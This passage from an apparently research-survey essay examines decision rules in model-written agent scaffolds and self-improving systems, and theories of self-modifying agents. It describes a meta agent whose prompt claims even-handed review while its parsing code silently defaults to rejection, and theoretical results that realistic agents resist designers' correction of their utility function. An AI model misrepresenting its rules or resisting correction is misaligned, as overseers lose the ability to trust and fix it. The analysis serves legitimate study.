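Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trace the same development in the archive of one run. The stern reviewer appeared in generation 39. By generation 54 the agent had concluded that such instructions were unreliable and advised later versions to "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It only partly followed this lesson, since the best reviewer's final prompt still tells the model to be thorough and critical.

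Requiring a paper to meet all seven criteria is a strict rule. If a paper has a 90% chance of meeting each one, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A reviewer that applied the rule literally would reject slightly more than half of such papers.

The benchmark gives the same credit for a correct acceptance as for a correct rejection, so the best policy is to accept a paper whenever acceptance is more likely than not. Rejecting doubtful papers by default raises the score only if the conferences turned down most of them. The two-stage prompt includes a factual reason for leaning towards rejection, which is that most papers have significant flaws. The model also wrote in the final prompt that "rejecting weak papers maintains scientific standards", a value that is not part of the designers' score and does not help predict the conference's decision.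 The meta agent later noted that one of its reviewers, generation 55, was too harsh.

A second set of edits, from the best agent for robot rewards, includes another version of the reviewer because one program handled both tasks. It accepted only papers that were strong on four or five of five criteria and leaned towards rejection in borderline cases. The next edit wrote a similar default into the code that reads the model's reply:

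```
if reply contains "accept" and does not contain "reject":  accept
otherwise:                                                 reject
```

This code would turn "I see no reason to reject this, so accept" into a rejection. That would rarely matter, because the prompt asks for a single word. But a later edit removed the prompt's lean towards rejection and added an instruction to weigh the evidence on both sides, and the published part of that edit does not change the code. Someone reading the prompt would conclude that the agent treats doubtful papers even-handedly, but the code still counts any unclear reply as a rejection.

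The best grader of Olympiad mathematics solutions is more elaborate. People wrote its original prompt, and the meta agent added a decision tree, worked examples and a list of common mistakes with counts from an earlier evaluation, such as 11 solutions that deserved partial credit and received none. The meta agent also specified how often each grade should occur: about 35% correct, 35% incorrect, 24% partial and 6% almost correct. These rates can help on the benchmark they came from, but they would mislead a grader marking the work of a stronger or weaker group of students.

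The grader's last edit also made the rule inconsistent. Under the edit, most good solutions have small gaps and should be graded "almost correct", but elsewhere in the prompt that grade is still supposed to be rare, at about 5%, and 30–40% of solutions are supposed to get full marks. The model that applies the prompt has to decide which instruction to follow, so the text alone does not determine how it grades.

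### Prompts and control flow

These agents are winners from a few long runs, so they may not be typical of what models write. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample. They gave coding agents a working target agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini and asked them to improve it on one of five benchmarks. The coding agents could evaluate their changes eight times per run and could not see the held-out test tasks. The original study had 105 runs, and the published paper adds 15 more with GEPA, an existing method for optimising prompts.

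| What did the editing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original target agents) | 0.50 |
| Claude Code on its own | 0.53 |
| GEPA | 0.54 |
| VeRO's agent, limited to prompts, tool descriptions and parameters | 0.54 |
| Claude Code with VeRO's tools | 0.55 |
| VeRO's agent, free to edit the code | 0.61 |

All these rows use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editing model. The gains came from tasks that require tools, such as searching for facts or handling a retail customer's request. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, even when Ursekar and colleagues raised the number of evaluations to 32.

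Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the edits that VeRO's agent made between evaluations. In every round after the first, the agent tried prompt changes more than half of the time. Edits also became less varied, perhaps because agents went back to prompts when more ambitious changes failed. The researchers describe a strong bias towards changing prompts over architecture. One variant in the sample could edit only prompts, but the others showed the same pattern. The preference seems to limit improvement, since the agent that could edit everything gained 11 points over the original and the restricted one gained only four.

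Changes to how an agent reaches its answer can also lower its accuracy. In one run, adding a tool that verified answers in several steps raised accuracy by 5.75 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, but lowered it by 17.8 points on SimpleQA, whose questions ask for single facts and don't need so much checking.

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build a scaffold. Six models each received a minimal program that could parse replies and register tools but scored zero on every benchmark. The program had no execution loop, tool-use policy, state management or verification, so the model had to write every rule about what to do next and when to stop. When each model ran its own scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged the highest score, 67.8, compared with 86.2 for human-engineered references. Seed 2.0 Pro averaged the lowest, 22.8. Opus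 4.8 slightly exceeded the human reference in writing and clearly beat it in data analysis, but it scored only 52.4% on a web research benchmark where the reference scored 92.2%.

The models then revised their scaffolds over ten rounds, using feedback from a set of development tasks. Some of the improvement was specific to those tasks. Qwen 3.7 Max gained 13.9 points on the development tasks but only 1.4 on held-out tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 13.4 and 3.2. The models replaced one official version with another 64 times. Of these replacements, 58 changed execution or control flow and 37 changed how tools worked.

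This is nearly the reverse of VeRO's result, and several differences in set-up could explain why. VeRO's coding agents started from agents with hand-written prompts, while HarnessDev's models had written the control flow themselves and were still getting it to work. VeRO counted every attempted change between evaluations, whereas HarnessDev counted differences between versions, and one new version can contain many changes. HarnessDev also used newer models. A preference for editing prompts therefore seems to depend on the starting point and is probably not a fixed habit of language models.

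Neither pattern is reassuring for a designer who cares about the action rule, because either kind of edit could change the example scaffold's decision theory.

Most such edits are probably more modest. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) ran the same procedure for evolving scaffolds across eight programming languages and three models, and found that the gains came from correcting recoverable execution errors. Evolution added little where the model rarely made errors that the procedure could detect, as with Python or GPT-5 mini. The paper describes the evolved scaffold as a "compensation layer" that helps a model apply abilities it already has. The study ran each setting only once and covered only software repair, but the DGM's check for empty patches fits this description well.

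Few benchmarks would detect a mismatch between a scaffold's stated rule and its actual behaviour. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks for scaffolds and finds that they all judge a scaffold by how well it does on tasks, and that none checks, clause by clause, whether it does what its specification says. The paper reviewer's prompt could contradict the code that reads the replies, and such benchmarks would not detect it as long as the score stayed high.

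### Are these rules causal or evidential?

None of the edits described here mentions a decision theory, but a rule can still imply one. Applying the rule to a problem on which the theories disagree shows whether it does.

Suppose we applied the DGM's patch rule to Newcomb's problem, with "only B" and "both" as the candidates instead of patches. The rule would try each option and record its payoff, resetting the world to its original state before each trial. Resetting the repository corresponds to keeping the contents of box B fixed, so trying "both" would always return $1,000 more, and the rule would select both boxes.

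The patch rule is therefore causal, but nobody needed to have CDT in mind to write it. The reset has an ordinary engineering purpose, which is to stop one failed patch from contaminating the next attempt.

An evidential version could instead look up how earlier agents in the archive had fared with each kind of patch. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that EDT needs only associations, which one can estimate by recording what similar agents observed, chose and received when they faced the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, the scaffold's records would show that one-boxers had ended up far richer, so it would take only box B.

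On a coding task, the two versions should nearly always pick the same patch. The hidden tests existed before the agent began, and nobody chose them by predicting its patch, so the patch affects the result only through what it does to the code. A careless evidential scaffold could still misread the records. If agents tend to try sweeping rewrites on the hardest issues, sweeping rewrites will be associated with failure even when they help. This has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, with difficulty as the lesion. But EDT requires comparing agents who saw the same thing, and most of the false association disappears once the scaffold compares attempts at equally hard issues.

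The paper-review task looks more like Newcomb's problem because the conference has already made its decision, just as the predictor has already filled or not filled box B. Let p be the probability that the conference accepted the paper, given its text. The agent earns one point for a correct answer:

| | Conference accepted | Conference rejected | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "accept" | 1 | 0 | p |
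| Answer "reject" | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

A causal agent uses the same probability of acceptance, p, in both rows and accepts if p is above one half. An evidential agent uses the probability of acceptance given both the text and its own answer. But its answer results from reading the text, and the conference never saw that answer. Once the agent has taken in everything it can learn from the paper, its answer gives it no further evidence about the conference's decision, so it uses the same p as the causal agent and gives the same answer.

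The expected score for each answer has to be calculated given the text as well as the answer. The median Hyperagents reviewer was right about 71% of the time. If it was equally reliable whichever answer it gave, then without the text the expected score would be 0.71 for both "accept" and "reject", and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

The same reasoning applies to the mathematics grader, whose verdict comes after the human expert's and is connected to it only through the solution they both read. These benchmarks can show whether a rule is accurate, too harsh or inconsistent, but not whether it is causal or evidential. Testing that would require a task in which something depends on a forecast of the agent's choice, or in which another agent's choice resembles the agent's own.

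### Asking the model directly

A model that writes a causal rule for a scaffold might not choose causally when it faces the decision itself. Comparing the two makes sense only when the same model writes the rule and follows it, which isn't the case in many of these experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the DGM's Polyglot rule, but OpenAI's o3-mini followed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the paper-review rules for GPT-4o to apply, and VeRO's editors wrote for GPT-4.1 mini. The same model did both in the DGM's SWE-bench run and when HarnessDev's models ran their own scaffolds.

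Even if the same model filled both roles, scores alone would not show whether the rules it writes match its own choices. The Hyperagents starting agent makes a single model call, which is the closest to a direct choice. But it scored zero in paper review because of a formatting failure, so we can't tell from the score which papers GPT-4o would have accepted without the checklist.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, which test for a decision theory more directly. Some questions test capability and have a correct answer, while others test attitude, and decision theorists disagree about how to answer them. In one attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One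 copy chooses first, and the other does not see the choice. CDT recommends defecting, while EDT recommends cooperating because the other copy will almost certainly make the same choice.

In one capability question, Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent and must decide whether to wear a sleep mask. *Characterising Decision Theories* notes that EDT, like CDT, takes both boxes when they are transparent. An EDT agent that can see the million learns nothing about the boxes from its own choice, so it takes the extra $1,000 as well. A good predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. If Alice follows EDT and the predictor takes the mask into account, she should wear it, because without seeing the boxes she would take only B and find it full. A model can answer this correctly without being an evidential reasoner itself, so a test of leanings has to separate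 capability questions from questions about what the model itself would choose.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two agents are by the share of the questions on which they give the same answer. Two agents that answer at random agree about 34.1% of the time. The same measure could compare a model's direct answers with those of a scaffold it wrote, although agreement would have to be well above 34.1% to mean much. Agreement on capability questions might show only that the model and the scaffold were both competent.

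The paper's main finding, that signals of similarity can induce cooperation, bears on decision theory too. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the other player will make the same choice with probability q, the evidential sums are

```
cooperate:  q * 2 + (1 - q) * 0  =  2q
defect:     q * 1 + (1 - q) * 3  =  3 - 2q
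```

so an EDT agent cooperates when q is above 75%. A CDT agent that cares only about its own payoff defects at every level of similarity. A model that starts to cooperate when it learns that the other player is similar is therefore behaving more like an evidential agent than a causal one.

Kindness towards similar agents would produce the same behaviour, though. Revealing the other player's move first could separate the two explanations. An EDT agent with purely selfish payoffs would then defect, for the same reason that it takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, whereas an agent that cared about its partner might still cooperate.

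A similar confusion affects a second test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. One of the behaviours is a tendency to one-box. The instructions for it describe someone who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term results, while the opposite instructions describe someone who is sceptical of such systems and wants an immediate, guaranteed reward.

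This contrast differs from the one between causal and evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist can accept that the predictor is right 99% of the time and still take both boxes, and an evidential decision theorist would also take both if they thought the predictor was no better than a coin toss. A model that two-boxes under these instructions might be reasoning causally, doubting the predictor or acting the part of an impatient person. A test that isolates the decision theory has to state the predictor's accuracy and check that the model believes it.

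### Programs that other players can read

Models also write decision rules in open-source games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's source code. Here is a well-known strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
def play(my_source, their_source):
    if their_source == my_source: return "cooperate"
    else:                         return "defect"
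```

With the payoffs above, if both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. In the ordinary one-shot game, self-interested players can always gain by defecting.

The strategy is also fragile, because one extra space in either program leads both to defect. A language model could in principle do better by judging what the other program does instead of comparing the text, but only if it judges correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict and classify such programs. They also had models write programs to play against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations. The models produced cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies,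 and adapted the mechanisms in their programs over repeated games.

Writing a cooperative program does not show that a model reasons evidentially, because a causal agent has the same reason to submit it. The other player reads the program before its own program moves, so the choice of program causes the other's cooperation. Visible code turns what would otherwise be a correlation between two similar players into a causal effect, so CDT and EDT can recommend the same program.

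For the same reason, a model can write one rule and follow another without contradicting itself. In Newcomb's problem, what a consistent agent would do depends on when the predictor makes its forecast:

| | Chooses directly, after the forecast | Writes a program after the forecast | Writes a program that the predictor reads before forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Program takes both | Program takes only B |
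| EDT | Only B | Program takes only B | Program takes only B |

In the last column, a CDT agent's direct choice differs from its program, and CDT itself explains the difference. Neither theory explains a mismatch if the model writes the program after the forecast. A model that took both boxes itself but wrote a one-boxing program then would be applying a different standard to the program than to its own choice, or might have misunderstood the timing.

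None of the studies discussed here has the same frozen model both answer a Newcomb-like problem and write a program to answer it. Such an experiment would have to state in every version when the forecast is made, and repeat each version many times because a model's answers can vary between runs. Researchers would also have to read the programs, because a scaffold that passes the question to the model and carries out the reply would match the model's own choices almost perfectly, but only because the model had written no decision rule into it.

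## Why an agent would keep or replace its own decision rule

Theorists have worked out whether several kinds of ideal agent would choose to rewrite their own code if they could. They usually start from Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will not want to change its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions pursue it too.

The argument does not extend to decision rules. An agent whose goal is to make money uses its decision rule to choose actions that serve that goal, and it may make more money by switching to another rule.

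### When an agent protects its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step on. In a variant, the agent instead picks its next utility function, which determines its policy.

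One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. The interface has a bug that lets the agent submit a command instead of a move. The command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action:

```
hedonistic:   Q = E[ u_next(h) + γ · V(h, π_now)  ]
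ignorant:     Q = E[ u_now(h)  + γ · V(h, π_now)  ]
realistic:    Q = E[ u_now(h)  + γ · V(h, π_next) ]
```

Here h is the history after the action, u is a utility function and π is a policy. "Now" marks the utility function and policy the agent has, and "next" marks those the action would install. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

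The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. It uses the bug, because a function that always returns 1 gives it the highest possible total. The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep making the choices, whatever it installs. It therefore values all rewrites equally and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it recognizes that the new policy will make the later choices. It does not use the bug, because it expects that a version of itself with the constant utility function would play bad chess.

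Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform equally well by the original utility function. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents that foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge them by their present goals. For the same reason, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they gave it the wrong one.

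The ten-line scaffold could be any of these three agents. Suppose one of its options is to replace its own program. In line 7, the model estimates what that option is worth, and its estimate depends on what it takes into account. If the prompt asked how highly the agent would rate the result afterwards, the scaffold would be hedonistic. If the prompt didn't mention that the new program will make the later decisions, the scaffold could easily be ignorant.

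The proof also relies on the assumption that what the agent observes next can depend on what it does in the world, but not on which policy it has installed. A predictor that reads the agent's code violates this assumption, and a realistic agent may then have a reason to change how it decides.

### Why CDT does not recommend itself

Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. It can rewrite its code tonight, before a predictor with 99% accuracy reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly. Keeping the two-boxing rule is worth $11,000, and rewriting to one-boxing is worth $990,000. EDT gives the same figures for the choice between the boxes. CDT accepts them here because the rewrite happens before the predictor reads the code, so it affects what goes into box B. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to make the switch.

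Now suppose the predictor read the code yesterday. Tonight's rewrite cannot change what is in box B, so CDT compares the options just as it compares the boxes themselves: the rewrite gains nothing and costs $1,000. The successor that a CDT agent would choose for itself therefore depends on dates:

```
if the predictor read the code after the rewrite:   take only B
otherwise:                                          take both
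```

Soares and Fallenstein show that, in general, an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) to choose its successor at time t chooses one that does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier.

The same thing can happen without a predictor, as their case of the copied agent shows:

1. At t = 1, a CDT agent may rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2, somebody copies it.
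3. At t = 3, each copy may rewrite itself.
4. At t = 4, the copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects).

At t = 1, the agent expects a payoff of 1 if it stays a defector and 2 if it becomes a cooperator, because the copying will duplicate whatever it has become, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, each copy at t = 3 treats the other's behaviour as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, rewriting is worth 2p and staying a defector is worth 2p + 1, so both copies remain defectors and get 1 each. The agent wants the same thing at both times, but by t = 3 its choice can no longer causally affect the other player.

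Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent could not repair this weakness even by rewriting itself early. Their example is a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy trading agent and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

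The agent would be better off if it were the kind that takes this chance to rewrite itself, because the researcher could foresee the rewrite from the original code and would then leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast comes from the old code, which a rewrite today can't affect. If the virus arrives anyway, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the agent stays willing to pay. Under some assumptions, it would even spend $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

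Scaffolds could face this problem because systems such as the DGM store their earlier versions. Anyone with access to the archive could base a forecast on an old version.

EDT is also unstable. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then asks the agent for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the request arrives, refusing would prove there is a scandal, so an EDT agent pays.

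Before any request arrives, however, EDT favours becoming an agent that refuses. A payer loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, for an average loss of $100.2 million. A refuser loses nothing when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these calculations about CDT and still defend it, because rewriting oneself and choosing between boxes are different acts with different effects. Soares and Fallenstein cite Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce as defenders of the view that it is rational to defect even against an exact copy, and agree that anyone who could reprogram just one of the copies should make it defect.

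Much of the disagreement is about whether a decision theory should guide an agent making a choice or a designer deciding what to build. Whoever writes line 6 of a scaffold is in the designer's position.

### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

The agents described so far calculate the value of a rewrite correctly, but a real agent might be mistaken. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a strict safeguard, in which an agent changes its code only after proving that the change is worth making.

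The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The search works like this:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code.
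2. It looks for a proof that running switchprog at a given time has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
3. If it finds a proof and the given time has not yet passed, the machine runs switchprog, which may rewrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on" includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so a proof shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later, as well as better than keeping the current code. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The comparison also accounts for all the later rewrites that this one leads to.

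The machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those could be about useful rewrites. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long.

For a scaffold around a language model, the axioms would also have to describe the model. This is possible in principle because a frozen model's weights are known. But a proof that a new prompt will raise the average score would have to establish how a model with billions of weights responds to every task the agent might receive.

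Proofs of narrower properties are more practical. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to reconsider systems that must prove properties of their self-modifications. For the ten-line scaffold, it should be easy to prove that an edited line 9 still returns the option with the highest value of EU. That proof would not show that the decision theory is unchanged, because the decision theory depends on how the model answers line 6.

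### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

An agent that acts only on proofs has a further problem when it wants to build a successor that works the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It arises as follows:

1. Agent A does something only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. A considers building agent B, which will also act only on proofs in T.
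3. To approve B, A has to prove in T that everything B does will be safe.
4. A knows that B will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". So A needs to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", for every possible b.
5. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X. T can therefore supply what A needs in step 4 only if it already proves that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

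So A can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as A does, and for the same reason it can't vouch for its own future reasoning. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states this result as a rule that an agent can trust only an agent whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. A could still start a chain of successors, but each would have to use a weaker system than the one before it, which is the opposite of self-improvement.

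*a simple model of the loebstacle* gives a small example with a sequence of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. Each agent works down a list of options and payoffs, starting with the highest payoff, and takes the first option that it can prove will pay at least that much. Sensible agents would continue for ever. But if the next agent first looks for a proof that exploding pays well, the present agent must first prove that the next agent will not find one. That requires proving that the formal system they share never proves this falsehood, and the system cannot prove that about itself.

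A can avoid the general claim in step 3 by checking B's actions one at a time only if it can predict them, but a successor is often worth building because it will find actions that A would not. The Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* uses that name, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about an agent whose exact outputs one cannot predict. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew from the way it searched that it would choose moves aimed at winning. In the formal theory, an agent doing Vingean reflection may refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action that B takes is safe", which are the statements for which Löb's theorem creates a problem.

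Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this as a safety problem, because the first agent's reasoning about its later versions has to be reliable even if they are far more intelligent. Making trust easier can create the opposite problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and can prove that its successor will make sure it is pressed. The agent leaves the button to its successor, each successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes constructions that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox but does not regard them as definitive.

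Most scaffolds do not need to solve this puzzle. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The ten-line scaffold can assign a probability of 0.95 to "my successor will choose well" and compare the result with its other options, without having to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Armstrong did not show that such an agent would preserve its properties. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport (2025), sketches results about this preservation for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent picks the best overall policy before it considers its observations, so it has less reason than a CDT or EDT agent to bind its future self.

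### Agents that make small mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when a self-modifying agent is slightly imperfect. It uses the model of Everitt and colleagues and considers four kinds of error. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor γ.

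Only suboptimal choice can get worse through self-modification. Suppose that an agent's first choice, which includes the choice of its next policy, falls short of the best possible by at most ε. If the policy that it ends up with loses an amount d at step t, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) · d from the point of view of step 1. The agent's error allows any loss for which this is no more than ε, so

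```
loss at step t  ≤  ε / γ^(t−1),   up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)
```

With γ = 0.9, an agent can expect a utility of at most 10. If ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23 and the full 10 at step 45. The agent could adopt a policy that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and is worthless afterwards, and the expected loss at the time of the choice would still be less than 0.1.

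An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does not deteriorate in this way. If its error at each step is at most 0.01, it can lose up to 0.2 in this example, but this limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1. The agent judges every rewrite by its current goals and rejects any that would serve them less well, so the error does not grow.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human corrects it. They also point out that the later losses hardly matter to an agent that really cares less about the future. But the losses do matter to designers who added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. A scaffold that relies on a model's estimates is an imperfect optimiser of this kind, and its designers will seldom know how large its ε is.

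### Statistical evidence in place of proof

The DGM uses test scores in place of proof, but the scores come from a limited number of tasks, so a high score can be due to luck. Several groups have since tried to recover part of the original guarantee with statistics.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability that a system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. The designer chooses an overall limit δ, such as 5%, and divides it among the attempts. One way is to allow attempt k an error probability of

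```
α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))
```

so that all the α_k together add up to δ, however many attempts there are. The candidate and the current version then work on the same fresh tasks. The test resembles a series of bets that the candidate will score higher. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1 + λX after each task, where X is the candidate's lead and λ sets the size of the bet, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α_k. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the probability of ever reaching that level is at most α_k. With δ at 5%, the stake has to reach 40 on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth.

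In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a system adjust the settings of a numerical integration method. When the system accepted any change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the statistical test, none of 2,000 runs did. The test raised final performance only from 75.8% to 77.7% and needed about nine times as many evaluations. In artificial trials, the method ended with worse performance than a simpler rule that applied the same 5% standard to every change, because the rising standard also rejected real improvements.

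This guarantee is weaker than the Gödel machine's. It only compares the candidate with the current version on one chosen score, and leaves out whatever the system might find by searching further. It also holds only if the system cannot edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. A change to any of these needs a separate justification.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tolerate some bad changes. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a chosen margin. They compared it with other rules on question answering and programming, using scaffolds around two frozen models. When the system accepted every change with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements on held-out tasks, compared with 2.78%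 under TRUST. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' stricter approach accepted only three changes in total across all runs.

TRUST's advantage in final performance was much smaller. Agents gained 24.8 percentage points on average with TRUST and 23.6 with the rule that accepted every apparent improvement, so most of the bad changes must have done little harm or been outweighed by good ones. The formal guarantee is also much looser than the measured 2.78%. With Gao and colleagues' settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes to make the agent worse by ten points or more.

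Another difficulty is that an agent can become too good for a test to confirm further improvements. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, start from the fact that an edit can fix some failures and break things that used to work. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, L the edit's contribution to the overall score from those tasks, and δ now the largest average change that the test allows on the rest. Then

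```
overall gain  ≥  L − (1 − Z) · δ
```

If the agent fails 4% of its tasks and δ is 0.05, L has to exceed 0.048. But fixing every failure would add only 0.04, so no edit can pass this rule, even one that breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues show that a rule can avoid this particular limit by measuring each edit's actual losses.

None of these tests measures the decision rule directly, but they would differ in which changes to it they accept. Suppose an edit switches line 6 from causal to evidential and has no effect on the score. Wu and colleagues' test requires a strict improvement, so it would almost certainly reject the edit. TRUST accepts changes that are not much worse than the current version, so it could accept the edit.

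### The rule, the model and the loop

In the theory of self-modifying agents, an agent uses its current decision rule to judge whether to keep that rule. The statistical tests instead use a separate program to decide whether to accept a change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a reason for this separation in its title. In the system it describes, the agent may write tests for its own changes, but a fixed program compares the old and new versions on hidden tasks before either goes into use.

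In a model-written scaffold, the editor and the retention rule make the judgment instead, so whether a designer's decision rule would last is three questions:

- **Would the rule keep itself?** This is the question of reflective stability.
- **Would the model keep it?** This depends on what the model does when someone asks it to improve the program, including whether it notices that an edit changes the rule.
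- **Would the loop keep it?** This depends on how versions with and without the rule score on the test tasks, and on what the retention rule does with those scores.

The loop and a CDT rule can favour the same choice. If the test tasks include a predictor who reads each new version before filling the boxes, the loop favours versions that one-box, and a CDT rule would also favour switching to one-boxing. If the predictor read only the starting version, box B has the same contents for every later version. Versions that take both boxes then score $1,000 more, so the loop and the rule both favour two-boxing.

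On ordinary programming tasks, neither the decision rule nor the loop favors one decision theory over another. The model's editing habits could then determine which one the agent uses, and experiments are needed to identify those habits.

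## How the outer loop decides which rewrites survive

Applying a retention rule is also a decision under uncertainty. The options are the versions in the archive, the evidence is their test results, and the goal is a good final agent. Line 13 of the example program picks the version with the best score, much as line 9 picks the action with the highest expected utility. But a score measures how well a version solves tasks now, while the quality of the final agent depends on how well the version's descendants will solve them.

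Always building on the highest-scoring agent is a poor policy. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of the DGM that did this, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on the Polyglot subset, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the standard version. Three runs of the standard version on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the Polyglot gap is probably not due to luck.

### How the DGM chooses a parent

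The DGM picks parents at random, but not with equal probabilities. An agent's weight depends on α, the share of test tasks it solved, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

```
s = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 · (α - 0.5)))      performance
h = 1 / (1 + n)                         novelty bonus
w = s · h                               weight
p = w / (sum of all weights)            chance that the DGM picks this agent
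```

The 10 sets how sharply s rises with the score, and 0.5 is the midpoint, the score at which s is one half. Consider an agent that solves half of its tasks and has four working children, and another that solves 30% and has none:

| α | n | s | h | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The weaker agent has the higher weight, so if the archive held only these two, the DGM would pick it 54% of the time. The stronger agent started with a weight of 0.50, but each working child reduced it, to 0.25, 0.17, 0.125 and finally 0.10. The rule therefore spreads edits over the archive instead of concentrating them on the current leader. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56, and the greedy variant would probably not have built on either.

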